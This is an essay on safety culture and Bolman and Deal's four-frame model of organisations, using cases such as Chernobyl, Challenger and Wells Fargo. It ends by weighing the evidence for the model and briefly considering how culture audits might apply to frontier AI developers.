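# Bolman and Deal's Four Frames and the Safety Culture of AI Developers

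## What is safety culture, and at what levels does it work?

Safety culture is the set of shared assumptions, values and habits that determine how an organisation treats danger when safety competes with other goals, such as speed or profit. The idea began in the nuclear industry and spread to aviation, medicine, shipping and construction. More recently, researchers have proposed auditing it at companies that build advanced AI.

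The four-frame model of Lee Bolman and Terrence Deal, two American management scholars, is one tool for studying an organisation's culture. They look at an organisation in turn as a structure, a group of people with needs, a contest for power and a set of shared meanings. No published study appears to have applied their model to AI developers. Whether it could help them find what is wrong with their safety culture and make lasting changes depends first on what a safety culture consists of and where in an organisation it sits.

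### Origins after Chernobyl

An advisory group to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations body for nuclear energy, introduced the term "safety culture" in its 1986 report on the Chernobyl accident. The psychologist James Reason's account of the accident in *Achieving a safe culture* (1998) helps explain why nuclear engineers started talking about culture. Chernobyl's managers had agreed to run a test, meant to improve reactor safety, that other Soviet plants had turned down because it required bypassing safety systems. The operators had recently won an award for delivering the most electricity to the grid. Soviet plants did not tell one another about accidents, so nobody learned from them. When the reactor's power fell dangerously low during the test, the operators continued and disabled one safety system after another. The reactor had a fatal design flaw that made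 it unstable at low power, but habits and beliefs at the plant and far above it led the operators to run it in that state.

The advisory group used the term again in 1988 and still left its meaning open. The IAEA's *Safety Culture* (1991) defined it as the "assembly of characteristics and attitudes in organizations and individuals" which ensures that nuclear plant safety issues get, "as an overriding priority", the attention their significance warrants. The group split this into two components, the framework of policies, clear responsibilities and resources that management provides, and the response of staff at every level to that framework. Good procedures are not enough if people follow them mechanically. The group expected every nuclear organisation to reply, "But this is what we do already", so it added a long list of questions for self-examination. The agency's 2016 wording, reproduced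 in the International Commission on Radiological Protection's glossary entry *Safety culture* (2019), no longer mentions nuclear plants.

Reason (1997), in *Engineering a Safety Culture*, complains that the IAEA definition specifies an ideal without the means of reaching it, but he has no doubt that safety culture matters. He notes that in 1995 the risk of being in a fatal accident varied by a factor of 42 between the world's airlines, from 1 in 260,000 to 1 in 11 million, although airlines fly much the same aircraft with crews trained to similar standards. Reason attributes most of that gap to safety culture. He does not test the claim against differences in wealth or national oversight, so the figure is consistent with a large effect of culture but does not show its size.

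His theoretical argument is stronger. A modern plant or airliner has many layers of defence, and an accident happens only when gaps in all of them line up. A single broken part or careless worker rarely causes this, but culture affects every layer at once. It can open gaps and leave known ones unrepaired.

### Schein's three layers

Reason imagines a case, based on two others from the safety consultant David Marx, in which a technician has to inspect an aircraft's fuselage for cracks at night. Airline policy calls for bright lights and a work stand to bring him close to the metal. He finds that the stand is broken and there are no strong lights. The shift is short-staffed and the aircraft is due to leave very soon. He believes he can either skip the inspection or walk underneath with a flashlight. He walks underneath and misses a dangerous crack.

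Edgar Schein (2014), in *National and Occupational Culture Factors in Safety Culture*, defines culture as what a group has learned over its history in solving its problems of survival and of holding together. It has three layers:

- **Artifacts** are what a visitor can see and hear, including how people behave. In the hangar these are the broken stand, the written procedure and the man with the flashlight.
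- **Stated values** (Schein's term is "espoused values") are what the group says it believes. The airline's policy on stands and lights expresses one: inspections deserve proper care.
- **Underlying assumptions** are beliefs so familiar that nobody voices them any more. The technician saw two options, and neither involved holding the aircraft. A likely assumption is that flights leave on time.

Reason does not apply these layers to the case, so that reading is an inference, and one man's choice cannot show what a whole workforce takes for granted. Schein recommends asking the group. He describes a consultant who asks workers which rules matter in their job, whether it is ever all right to break them, and, if so, why. The third question gets at their assumptions. In one case in New York, workers in manholes had stopped wearing their safety glasses on hot days because the glasses steamed up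 and they could not see their work, so more reminders about eye protection would not have helped.

Schein thinks the assumptions are the core of a culture and that it makes sense to describe a safety culture only in terms of them. An assessor who looks only at policies and equipment may record the stated value and miss the belief that overrides it.

### Reason's informed culture

Reason starts from practices. He argues that a safety culture is, for practical purposes, an *informed culture*, in which the people who run a system have current knowledge of the human, technical, organisational and environmental factors that determine its safety. Such a culture has four parts.

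In a *reporting culture*, people are willing to report errors and near misses. The technician would tell the airline that he had inspected by flashlight, ideally before anyone found the crack. He will do so only in a *just culture*, where staff trust that they won't be punished for honest reports and know what conduct will be punished. To separate the two, Reason borrows a test of whether another technician with the same training would have acted differently in the same circumstances. If the answer is probably no, blame is pointless. Blame would make more sense if the stand had been in working order and the technician had not bothered to fetch it.

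A *flexible culture* lets authority move to whoever has the relevant expertise when pressure rises. On the US Navy aircraft carriers that Reason cites, experienced petty officers advise commanders during intense flying, and the normal chain of command resumes afterwards. In the hangar, the technician or his supervisor could hold the flight. In a *learning culture*, people draw the right conclusions from reports and act on them. Here, that means mending the stands and investigating why the shift was short-staffed. Reason thinks a learning culture is the easiest part to set up and the hardest to make work, because there is always something more urgent to do than act on a finding.

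There is some evidence for the reporting part. At British Airways, the filing rate for safety reports more than tripled between 1990 and 1995, while the number of reports rated severe or high risk fell by two-thirds between early 1993 and early 1995. These figures are encouraging, but there was no comparison airline. A Swedish study that Reason also cites is less encouraging. A new reporting scheme brought in more suggestions from workers but no significant drop in accidents. After training in recognising critical incidents, injuries became 56 per cent less severe, but accidents were as frequent as before.

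Schein and Reason differ on whether culture is something an organisation *is* or something it *has*. Reason sides with managers, who prefer "has". He argues that nobody can change adults' values according to a plan, but a company can change its structures and practices, and people who act differently may come to think differently. By the end of his chapter, he concedes that an airline could have all four parts on paper and still lack a safety culture. Schein's account is better for finding out why people ignore a rule, while managers can start putting Reason's into practice immediately.

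### Culture and climate

Staff surveys measure *safety climate*, the perceptions and attitudes about safety that employees share at a given time, though companies often claim that they measure safety culture. Climate can shift within weeks, for instance when a colleague starts cutting corners, while culture changes slowly and usually outlasts such episodes. Climate is still worth measuring, since meta-analyses have found strong relationships between it and workplace injuries, but it is dangerous to treat a climate score as a measure of culture.

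The National Academies' *Safety Culture* (2024), part of a review of US aviation safety, describes how the Federal Aviation Administration surveyed its own safety office. In 2022 the office used a general questionnaire on organisational culture, and 30 per cent of staff responded. In 2023 it used a survey designed around safety, and 37 per cent responded. The US nuclear regulator gets response rates of 70 per cent or more. Aviation officials took the 2023 answers as a sign that employees felt free to speak up without fear of retribution. They may be right, but nearly two-thirds of the staff did not answer, and employees who fear retribution might well be among them. The National Academies committee regards the scores as the least important product of such a survey. Their main use is to start conversations, in interviews and focus groups, that reach deeper levels of the culture.

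### Four levels

Influences on safety act at four levels: the individual, the team, the company, and the industry with its regulators.

For *individuals*, safety culture depends on whether they know the hazards, care about them and believe their own actions make a difference. A nurse who questions a wrong dose is probably more likely to do so again if the doctor corrects it than if the doctor ignores the question. In a *team*, the main influences are cohesion and psychological safety, the shared belief that colleagues will not ridicule or attack someone for speaking up. In a *company*, leaders set an example by what they do when safety is expensive, and staff who never meet those leaders learn what is expected of them from policies and budgets.

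These influences form a culture through a feedback loop. They affect how likely employees are to share information, help one another, report incidents, and reward and punish fairly. Those actions affect how safe the work is, and people learn from the results. If the lessons are consistent for long enough, across enough of the workforce, they become assumptions. This account combines many earlier models, and nobody has tested it as a whole. It also implies that in industries where accidents are rare, employees can learn to trust unsafe practices. Most aircraft have no dangerous crack, so a technician who inspects by flashlight will rarely miss one, and he and his colleagues will learn from each safe landing that the flashlight is good enough.

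The fourth level lies outside the company. The IAEA placed legislation at the top of its scheme, because governments set the conditions in which plant operators work. Regulators also have their own cultures. IAEA investigators concluded that the culture of Japan's nuclear regulator had contributed to the Fukushima disaster of 2011. According to a later analysis, summarised by the National Academies, the regulator lacked independence from industry, failed to act on credible warnings and was complacent about risk.

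A company can be less unified than the word suggests. Schein finds at least three subcultures in every organisation: those of executives who watch the finances, engineers who want to design human error out of the system, and operators who deal with daily surprises. He doubts that one set of safety assumptions ever covers all three. A member of an electricity crew told him that when management gives one person a job that two used to do, that person may be able to do it, but not as safely.

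### Levels and frames

A *level* is the scale at which something happens, while a *frame*, in Bolman and Deal's sense, is a way of looking at an organisation that draws attention to some causes and remedies and hides others. The structural frame focuses on roles and rules, the human resource frame on people's needs and skills, the political frame on interests and power, and the symbolic frame on stories and meaning. Any of the four can apply at any level, as these illustrations from aircraft maintenance, which are not Bolman and Deal's own, show.

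| Level | Structural frame | Human resource frame | Political frame | Symbolic frame |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | A technician's written duties | Skill in spotting cracks | Standing to hold up a departure | Pride in careful work |
| Team | A shift's checklist | Enough people on the shift | Who wins when maintenance and dispatch disagree | Stories about past misses |
| Company | The airline's inspection procedure | Training and staffing policy | Money for stands or for new routes | What managers praise in public |
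| Industry and regulators | A national inspection rule | A shared pool of trained engineers | Lobbying over the cost of a rule | The memory of a famous crash |

The structural column contains some kind of rule at each of the four levels, and the team row contains four different explanations for what goes wrong on one shift. An investigator therefore has to choose both a frame and a level. Calling a problem structural doesn't specify whether the shift, the airline or the regulator has to act.

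### Durability

Reason describes the ideal safety culture as an engine that keeps running whatever the leader's personality or the commercial worries of the moment. An observer can check for this ideal by looking for *durability*, meaning that a safety practice survives deadlines, reorganisations, changes of leader and decisions in which keeping it requires a sacrifice.

Observing durability means writing down what the practice requires, waiting for one of those strains, and recording whether people carried out the practice in full, cut it down, waived it or dropped it. If they waived it, it matters who had the authority to do so and whether the practice came back afterwards. A practice that has never been under strain has not yet proved durable, however long it has existed.

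The content of a practice needs checking as well as its name. An airline could log a fuselage inspection every night for ten years while the inspection shrank from one done on a work stand under bright lights to a walk around the plane with a flashlight. A lasting practice can also be harmful. Reason describes how Royal Navy crews, from the 1860s to the 1880s, polished their ships' watertight doors until they no longer kept out water, because captains won promotion for gleaming ships.

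### Frontier AI developers

A *frontier AI developer* is a company that builds AI models at or near the limit of current capability. Because that limit keeps moving, lawmakers often rely on a proxy, the amount of computation used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act, for example, sets its threshold for models with "systemic risk" at 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. A *frontier safety framework* is a developer's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its models, such as help with building weapons or loss of human control. Examples include Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, both first published in 2023.

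*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reports the argument that audits of developers' risk procedures and safety culture should be common practice, as in other high-risk industries. The IAEA already does something similar at nuclear sites, where it reviews documents and interviews staff about their attitudes to risk. It is uncertain how well this method would work for AI developers. Schein warns that a safety programme that works in construction or mining may be useless in a chemical or nuclear plant, because the hazards and the people differ. AI laboratories differ from nuclear plants even more than chemical plants do. Schein's layers of culture still suggest where an auditor should be careful. A frontier safety framework is a stated value, like the airline's policy on stands and lights, and the assumptions beneath it become visible when a model is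 due for release and a test is running late.

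## What are the four frames, and how do they guide change?

According to Vuori's *Understanding academic leadership using the four-frame model*, Bolman and Deal developed the model for a course on organisational theory they were planning at Harvard, and wanted to combine the field's rival schools into something that they both found satisfactory. They published it in 1984 in *Modern Approaches to Understanding and Managing Organizations*. The book became *Reframing Organizations* in 1991, and later editions have kept the same four frames at its core.

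Vuori regards the model as a compilation of existing schools of thought rather than a theory in its own right. The model supplies four sets of questions but does not predict which cause is at work in a given company, as a theory might. The investigator still has to judge which answers matter most.

Bolman and Deal (2017), in *The Power of Reframing*, treat a frame as a mental model. They think that when intelligent managers fail, it is usually because they misread the situation, much as a doctor may settle on the first plausible diagnosis and overlook the symptoms that don't fit. Their remedy is *reframing*, or looking at the same situation through a different frame.

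### The structural frame

On 11 September 2001, police helicopter crews radioed that the north tower of the World Trade Center was close to collapse, more than twenty minutes before it fell. Most police officers got the warning and escaped. But police and fire department radios were not linked, and the two departments had set up their command posts three blocks apart. When the tower came down, 121 firefighters died. Bolman and Deal (2017), in *Reframing Organizations*, use the case to introduce the structural frame, because the rescuers had courage and skill but no workable way to coordinate. They concede that better coordination might not have been enough, since the fire department's radios were unreliable in tall buildings.

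The structural frame rests on the assumption that organisations exist to achieve set goals. They do so best when people specialise, when someone coordinates their work, and when reason prevails over personal agendas. The structure also has to fit the organisation's circumstances, such as its technology and workforce. If performance suffers, the remedy is to analyse the problem and restructure. Its metaphor is a factory or machine, and its central concepts are goals, roles, rules and reporting lines. A manager using this frame asks how to divide the work and then coordinate it.

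Bolman and Deal cite the management scholars Paul Adler and Bryan Borys, who argue that formal rules raise morale when they help people do their work and lower it when they get in the way. Managers who rely on the structural frame alone tend to overestimate what authority can achieve and neglect whatever the organisation chart leaves out. In Reason's hangar, such a manager might rewrite the inspection procedure even though it was already right.

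### The human resource frame

When the electric grid failed at Nucor's steel mill in Hickman, Arkansas, three of the company's electricians in other states went there without waiting for orders. They camped at the plant and worked 20-hour shifts with local staff until the power was back. Nucor's base pay was below the industry average, but its workers earned large bonuses in good years, had a lot of say over their work and took pride in the company.

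Bolman and Deal tell this story to show what happens when an organisation suits its people. The human resource frame assumes that organisations exist to serve human needs, not the other way round. Organisations need people's talent and energy, and people need the careers and pay that organisations provide. A poor fit between the two harms at least one of them. The frame's metaphor for an organisation is a family, and its central concepts are needs, skills and relationships. Employers ask how to find and keep people with the right skills and attitudes, while employees ask how well the place will work for them.

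The human resource frame grew out of the work of Mary Parker Follett and Elton Mayo, who objected to the belief that employees had no rights beyond a pay cheque. It also draws on the psychologist Abraham Maslow's hierarchy of needs, though the evidence for it is modest.

On its own, the frame encourages a romantic view in which everyone wants to grow and collaborate, and it hides conflict and scarcity. The Nucor story also suggests that a devoted workforce isn't necessarily a safe one, a danger the book does not mention. The electricians volunteered out of commitment, and twenty-hour shifts of electrical work are hazardous.

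### The political frame

The night before the space shuttle *Challenger* took off in January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the shuttle's booster rocket motors, urged NASA to wait for warmer weather. They feared that the rubber seals in the rocket joints would fail in the cold. One NASA manager replied, "My God, Thiokol, when do you want me to launch? Next April?" Thiokol's managers then overruled their engineers and recommended the launch. The seals failed almost immediately, and all seven astronauts died.

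Bolman and Deal look at the interests behind the decision rather than the managers' characters. Based on an ambitious flight schedule, NASA had told Congress that the shuttle would eventually pay for itself, but it managed only eight of the 14 flights planned for 1985. Thiokol was defending a billion-dollar contract while its monopoly was under attack. In 2003, after a second shuttle, *Columbia*, broke up on its way home, investigators found that nobody had fixed the institutional causes of the first disaster, and they warned that replacing people would not be enough.

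The political frame has five propositions. Organisations are coalitions of individuals and interest groups. Coalition members have lasting differences in values, beliefs, information and interests. Most important decisions allocate scarce resources. Scarcity and lasting differences make conflict central and power the most important asset. Goals therefore emerge from bargaining rather than simply coming down from the top. The frame's metaphor for an organisation is a jungle, and its questions are who gets what and who has the power to decide. On this view, politics is normal, and managers have to handle it because they can't abolish it.

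People who see only politics can make their own suspicions come true. They expect scheming, act accordingly, and miss chances for rational discussion and cooperation. They may also miss causes that involve no selfish motive. For example, an engineer or manager may push contradictory evidence aside to preserve their view of the world. Bolman and Deal quote the sociologist Diane Vaughan, who studied the *Challenger* accident and stressed this tendency.

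### The symbolic frame

In the symbolic frame, an event's meaning is more important than the event itself, and the same event can mean different things to different people. When people face uncertainty, they create symbols that give them direction and hope. Many activities matter more for what they express than for what they produce. Culture holds an organisation together through shared meaning. The frame's central concepts are myth, ritual, ceremony, story and hero, and its metaphors for an organisation are a temple, a carnival or a theatre.

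The theatre metaphor is especially useful for judging safety measures. Bolman and Deal observe that planning and evaluation often fail to achieve their official purposes but survive because they reassure an audience. They suggest asking what any such performance expressed and what it legitimised. Their ethics case on Siemens, a German engineering company, can be read as a performance for outsiders. Siemens hid more than $1 billion in bribe money around the world while setting up a toothless process for monitoring bribery, and it told managers who oversaw the bribes to sign pledges denying that they had done so.

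Medtronic, a medical device company, had rituals too. Every new employee attended a ceremony and received a bronze medallion showing a patient rising from the operating table. Bill George, the chief executive, learned that a recently promoted head of European operations kept a secret account, apparently for paying doctors. He asked the man to resign at once and made the incident public. An outsider could not have told Medtronic from Siemens by the ceremony alone, because the difference showed only when upholding the stated value required a sacrifice.

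The symbolic frame comes closest of the four to Schein's underlying assumptions, but treating safety culture as only a symbolic matter would repeat the error of relying on a single frame. Symbols can be fluff or camouflage, and an awkward attempt to inspire people may embarrass them.

### Matching frames to situations

The four frames do not deserve equal weight in every case. Bolman and Deal offer five questions for choosing among them.

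| Question | If yes | If no |
|---|---|---|
| Are individual commitment and motivation essential to success? | Human resource, symbolic | Structural, political |
| Is the technical quality of the decision important? | Structural | Human resource, political, symbolic |
| Are ambiguity and uncertainty high? | Political, symbolic | Structural, human resource |
| Are conflict and scarce resources significant? | Political, symbolic | Structural, human resource |
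| Are you working from the bottom up? | Political, symbolic | Structural, human resource |

Decisions that depend on technical quality call for data and logic, but some decisions have no technical answer. One college spent three months arguing over a graduation speaker because the faculty wanted a scholar and the students wanted a film star. Analysis works best when goals are clear and people understand the technology. When either is ambiguous, self-interest and the search for meaning have more influence. Human resource methods work best where people have reasons to collaborate, and are weaker where one group's gain is another's loss. Junior staff lack the authority to restructure a company, so they have to look for allies or for symbols that draw attention to their cause.

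Eddy (2017), in *Seeing the World Through Multiple Frames*, gives an example from the College of William and Mary. Her doctoral programme had ten required courses, while several competitors had four. She pointed this out at a meeting, expecting the logic to persuade her colleagues, but lost the vote to powerful senior colleagues, some of whom had favourite courses at stake. For her second attempt, she covered the whiteboard with a colour-coded banner comparing the programmes and presented the change as being in the students' interests. It passed easily. The banner also displayed the evidence more clearly, so its symbolism may not fully explain the result.

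The questions can also point to different frames at once. Before the *Challenger* launch, technical quality was vital, which points to the structural frame, but conflict was intense and money was short, which points to the political and symbolic frames. Bolman and Deal warn against applying the questions mechanically and describe choosing a frame as playing probabilities. In hazardous work, though, technical difficulty, uncertainty and commercial pressure often occur together. When they do, the questions rarely rule out a frame, and they are more useful as a reminder of what an engineer or an executive is likely to overlook.

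### Wells Fargo through four frames

Wells Fargo, one of the largest banks in the United States, advertised itself as a friendly community bank while its managers pressed branch staff to sell customers more products, which it called "solutions". In September 2016 the public learned that employees had opened about two million accounts that customers had not asked for, mostly without the customers' knowledge.

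Bolman and Deal recount that the warnings began eleven years earlier, in 2005, when employees started reporting colleagues' cheating to human resources and an ethics hotline. One branch manager in Arizona was covering for a colleague elsewhere when he found staff opening accounts for fake businesses. He called human resources, which told him to call the hotline. The ethics staff asked for specific data, so he looked it up and sent it in. A month later the bank fired him for improperly looking up account information.

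In 2013 the *Los Angeles Times* reported on phony accounts at local Wells Fargo branches. The bank sent employees to seminars that told them not to open accounts customers didn't want, but it kept rewarding sales. Eventually it fired more than 5,000 lower-level employees and offered a $125 million exit bonus to the executive who had overseen them.

The readings that follow are inferences from the facts of this case, because the book does not analyze it frame by frame the way it analyzes the long rivalry between the FBI and the CIA.

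**Structural.** The bank set sales targets that many employees thought they could meet only by cheating, and it also prohibited cheating. Managers tracked and rewarded sales, so the targets took priority. The hotline was also poorly designed, because its staff relied on the person reporting the problem to gather the evidence, which exposed him to dismissal. The bank could have lowered the targets, stopped paying for accounts that customers never used, and given investigators their own access to the data.

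**Human resource.** Employees felt trapped because they needed their jobs and believed they would lose them if they were honest. The seminars were meant to correct a lack of knowledge, but people who had been reporting the practice since 2005 plainly knew it was wrong. They needed attainable goals and protection from retaliation more than training. Volkswagen's engineers were in a similar position around 2008, when they realised they could not build the clean diesel cars their company had promised. Working under a management that one industry insider called "a reign of terror", they designed software to cheat on emissions tests.

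**Political.** Managers at every level of the bank had sales incentives, so many stood to lose if the cheating stopped. The Arizona manager had evidence but no powerful allies. When the scandal broke, lower-level staff bore most of the consequences. One remedy under this frame would be to give the ethics office a protector outside the sales hierarchy, such as a committee of the board, with enough power to stop a dismissal.

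**Symbolic.** The advertisements portrayed a company that cared for people, but branch staff could draw a different conclusion from the dismissal of colleagues who reported fraud. To anyone who heard about those dismissals, the seminars would have looked like theatre. A public apology to the dismissed employees, with an offer to reinstate them, might have begun to repair the damage in a way that a new slogan could not.

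The readings support one another and explain why the seminars failed. Training did not change the targets, the balance of power or what the dismissals had taught staff. The readings also show that a *speak-up channel*, a formal route for staff to report safety or ethical concerns, can exist for years and still endanger the people who use it.

Bolman and Deal call the leaders of Wells Fargo and Volkswagen "clueless", but they allow that those leaders may have known about the cheating and hoped it would stay hidden. If so, the leaders understood what was happening and benefited from it, and better mental models would have done little to change their behavior. Any remedy would have had to come from people with power over them.

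### Four barriers to change

The model is meant to guide change as well as diagnose problems. Bolman and Deal use each frame to predict a particular barrier to change and propose a remedy for it. The last column of this table applies their scheme to a hypothetical example that is not theirs, in which Reason's airline gives technicians the right to hold a flight.

| Frame | Barrier | Remedy | When technicians can hold a flight |
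|---|---|---|---|
| Structural | Confusion; loss of direction, clarity and stability | Communicate; realign and renegotiate formal roles and policies | Nobody knows who decides if a dispatcher disagrees |
| Human resource | Anxiety and uncertainty; people feel incompetent | Training, participation and psychological support | Technicians fear making a costly mistake |
| Political | Loss of power; conflict between winners and losers | Arenas where people can renegotiate issues and form new coalitions | Dispatchers lose control of the timetable |
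| Symbolic | Loss of meaning and purpose; clinging to the past | Rituals of transition that mourn the past and celebrate the future | Staff who took pride in punctuality feel devalued |

**Confusion and realignment.** One school system decided that principals should supervise classroom teaching and trained them to observe and advise teachers. Nobody asked who would take over the principals' administrative work, or how their visits would affect existing agreements with teachers about authority. Supplies arrived late, relations with parents deteriorated, and some teachers resented the visits. The training hadn't freed any time for the new work, and by the middle of the year most principals had gone back to their old duties. The school system should have decided beforehand which duties would move, who would take them on, and what authority would go with them.

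**Anxiety and training.** A large company bought new technology that it expected to halve the time between order and delivery. Its experienced sales staff suddenly felt like beginners. When the chief executive heard of their worries, he told someone to have the new head of human resources "throw something together". The training never happened, and a year later the technology had not met expectations. A hospital did better with a new information system. It built a simulation lab where representatives of every affected group practised on hypothetical cases with coaches and used what they learned to solve problems before the system went live. Bolman and Deal add that resistance is often sensible, because staff may be right that a change is a mistake. Participation can therefore improve a plan as well as win support for it.

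**Conflict and arenas.** An *arena* is a setting with rules, referees and spectators, in which opposing groups can bargain openly. Without one, disputes stay hidden and later break out in ways nobody controls. At a drug company facing competition from cheaper generics, one group of managers wanted to raise a drug's price, another wanted to lower it, and a third wanted to keep it the same and cut costs. Each group produced reports supporting its own position. The management scholar Ian Mitroff got them to write down their assumptions about the people who mattered most, the doctors who prescribed the drug. They found that none of them knew how doctors would react to a price change, so they agreed to try an increase in selected markets. The groups still had different interests, but they now had a way to settle the factual question.

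**Loss and ritual.** Even a welcome change can feel like a bereavement. Nurses in one intensive care unit remained unhappy for ten years before they traced the cause to their move from an old building. The new owners of a newspaper tried to deal with such feelings at the start by holding a mock funeral. They invited the staff to a room full of black balloons, where photographs of hated former managers lay on the lid of an open coffin. One by one, employees described life under these managers, tore up a picture and threw it into the coffin. A jazz band played a dirge, the coffin was removed, and the staff had lunch under balloons in the new company's colours. The chief executive later reported better morale and circulation, but he had planned the event himself, and the change of ownership alone could have raised morale.

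Bolman and Deal draw a "waterline" through the four barriers. Above it lie structural and human resource problems, which organisations usually address. Political and symbolic problems lie below it, because managers find politics distasteful and symbols hard to grasp. On this account, a company that responds to a safety failure with a new policy and a training course has dealt only with the problems above the waterline.

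### The claim that partial change fails

Bolman and Deal cite a survey of 250 American companies by the consulting firm Bain. Only 12 per cent achieved what they had set out to do with a change, 50 per cent settled for a significant shortfall, and 38 per cent missed by a wide margin. The book states an "iron law" that limited, top-down thinking almost always fails. Bolman and Deal add that, across the scores of innovations they have studied, managers keep falling short because they use only one or two frames.

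They then compare three companies. At 3M, a manufacturer known for inventions such as the Post-it note, a new chief executive introduced Six Sigma in 2001. Six Sigma aims to reduce defects through measurement and standard procedures. Productivity rose and costs fell, but research projects now had deadlines and fixed stages, and the flow of new products slowed. The chief executive left in 2005, and his successor thought the company had valued sameness too highly. At the department store chain JC Penney, Ron Johnson, who had run Apple's shops, replaced coupons and sales with constant low prices. The idea was rational, but many customers enjoyed hunting for bargains. He skipped market tests, and one of his senior recruits openly despised the old company culture. The board dismissed him after 17 months.

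Ford is the success story. Alan Mulally took over in 2006, when the carmaker was on course to lose $13 billion that year. His measures covered all four frames:

- **Structural:** He simplified the management structure and replaced dozens of high-level meetings with one weekly review. Executives had to mark each item green, yellow or red.
- **Human resource:** He kept most of the senior team, ate in the staff cafeteria and answered employees' emails.
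- **Political:** He won over the board and the Ford family and bargained with the car workers' union for lower costs, in return for building more cars in America.
- **Symbolic:** He took his vision for the company from a 1925 advertisement by Henry Ford about opening the highways to everyone.

The weekly review is the part of Mulally's approach closest to safety culture. Executives used to bring thick binders to meetings and hide bad news in the details. Mulally told them it was all right not to know an answer, since they would all be back the following week. He was trying to build what Reason calls a reporting culture at the top of the company.

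These cases make the claim plausible but do not establish it. Bain's figures show how often change disappoints but do not explain why. The three companies also differed in many ways besides how many frames their leaders used. Ford was in such danger that its union had good reason to compromise, and 3M may have struggled because standard procedures are bad for invention. Anyone who knows the outcome can find a neglected frame in a failure and all four frames in a success. To test the claim, researchers would need to compare cases in which the person rating which frames leaders used did not know the outcome.

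Bolman and Deal borrow a sequence of eight stages for change from John Kotter, a leadership scholar. Leaders create urgency, assemble a guiding team, form a vision, communicate it, remove obstacles, secure early successes, persist when things get difficult and build a culture that supports the new ways. Each stage can involve several frames. For instance, creating urgency may take a compelling story, open meetings and private negotiations with influential people. The stages can overlap, and leaders sometimes have to return to an earlier one.

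One of Bolman and Deal's suggestions could harm a safety programme. To remove obstacles, they propose a few "public hangings", meaning firing or demoting prominent opponents. This may show that a leader is serious, but Reason's reporting culture depends on trust that honest objections go unpunished. Employees who see a critic fired may lose that trust, even if the critic was opposing the safety programme.

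### Frames as parts of a culture

University science departments also struggle to make change last. Researchers have good evidence that students learn more when they take an active part in class, but many lecturers don't teach that way, and some try it and stop. *Four frames for systemic change in STEM departments* (Reinholz and Apkarian, 2018) cites a review of 191 efforts to change the teaching of science and related subjects. Nearly 60 per cent relied on narrow approaches, such as publicising a good method or ordering staff to use it, which the reviewers judged "clearly not effective". This supports the iron law's claim that narrow efforts fail, but it doesn't show that using all four frames together would succeed.

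In adapting the model to departments, Reinholz and Apkarian alter what a frame is. For its creators, a frame exists in the mind of the observer. Reinholz and Apkarian define culture itself as an evolving set of structures and symbols, together with the power relationships between people that result. The four frames become four interacting parts of one thing:

- **Structures** are the roles, routines, practices and incentives that organise how people interact.
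- **Symbols** are the values, language and ways of thinking that give those structures their meaning.
- **People** have their own goals, needs, identities and capacity to act.
- **Power** comes from formal rank, professional reputation, alliances, and aspects of identity such as race and gender.

The structural frame can be paired with the symbolic frame, and the human resource frame with the political frame. As an example of the first pairing, most departments hold staff meetings. In some, everyone attends and helps to decide. In others, few people are expected to come, and the leaders announce what they have already decided. The structure is the same, but staff understand it differently. An auditor who recorded only that meetings took place would miss this difference.

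The pairing is also relevant to the disagreement between Reason and Schein over whether managers can change a culture deliberately. Reinholz and Apkarian, citing Schein, warn that attacking people's attitudes directly tends to provoke hostility, because it implies that something is wrong with how they think. They recommend introducing a new structure and using it to start conversations that may shift attitudes. Like Reason, they begin with practices, but don't expect a practice to work as intended unless its meaning changes too.

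For each part of the culture, they separate the *product* of change, meaning what will be different, from the *process* of getting there. Their example is a department they call Runes. It had taken part in an earlier scheme that gave each funded department about $650,000 over five years to improve its teaching. When the outside support ended, the improvements began to slip. Five members of staff, four of them instructors without tenure-track posts, then formed a team with two outside facilitators and met for 16 one-hour sessions during the 2014–15 academic year.

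The team designed a new structure in which coordinators would bring together the teachers of related courses and keep the curriculum coherent. It also wrote a framework for student learning that added critical thinking and professional skills to subject knowledge, hoping to gradually change what colleagues valued. Instructors without tenure-track posts would serve as coordinators, which gave them a voice in decisions about teaching.

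The process took account of the same four parts. Team members chose their own goal, which gave them a reason to persist. They suspected that students were taking courses in the wrong order, but had only anecdotes. Because their colleagues were scientists, who respond to evidence, the team analysed university records and showed them that students' paths through the degree varied enormously. The team also talked regularly with the head of department and the relevant committees to gauge support before making a formal proposal.

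The project's designers had drawn on research about organisational change but not on the four frames, which Reinholz and Apkarian applied afterwards. The case therefore shows that the frames can describe a change in detail, but not that using them makes a change more likely to succeed. The department released the coordinators from a total of three courses a year and so began to support the work with its own teaching time, which is a sign of commitment that an observer can check.

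## How strong is the evidence for the four-frame model?

In the Runes department, the frames described a change that other ideas had guided. But Bolman and Deal also claim that managers who can use several frames do better than managers who rely on one or two. Many researchers have tried to test this, mostly in schools and universities, and they usually find that people rate multi-frame managers more highly. It is much less clear what a high rating proves, especially about safety. The main studies did not count accidents or check whether a change lasted.

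### Bolman and Deal's own studies

Bolman and Deal published their best-known test of the model in *Human Resource Management* in 1991. It combined a survey with managers' written accounts of critical incidents, meaning difficult episodes from their own work in which they had to lead. The researchers coded each account for the frames it contained. Their samples from this period included American college presidents, senior university administrators, school superintendents and principals from Singapore.

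In every sample, managers rarely used more than two frames, and almost none used all four. Which frames they used depended partly on where they worked. College presidents used the symbolic frame much more than other administrators did, and politics figured more in the American accounts than in the Singaporean ones. Managers may have left things out of their accounts. A principal who spent a month winning over the school board, for example, may prefer not to write about it. But it is harder for managers to make themselves look good in their own words than by agreeing with a list of admirable qualities.

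The survey covered managers in higher education, schools, government and private companies, and measured which frames were associated with a reputation for effectiveness. The structural frame was the best predictor of a high rating as a *manager* and the worst predictor of a high rating as a *leader*. The reverse was true of the symbolic frame. The political frame usually predicted both ratings better than the human resource frame did. Vuori points out that this contradicts what many management trainers believe. In universities, using several frames seemed essential, while in companies a high rating as a manager was associated mainly with the structural frame.

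### The Leadership Orientations instrument

The survey used Bolman and Deal's Leadership Orientations questionnaire, which most later researchers have also used. Leaders fill in one version about themselves, and colleagues or subordinates fill in another about the leader. The first part contains 32 statements about behaviour, eight for each frame, and respondents mark how often each one is true, from 1 (never) to 5 (always). In the second part, on leadership style, respondents have to choose between the frames. In the third, they rate the leader's overall effectiveness against other people they have known in similar positions, with 5 meaning the top fifth. The last part collects background details such as gender and job.

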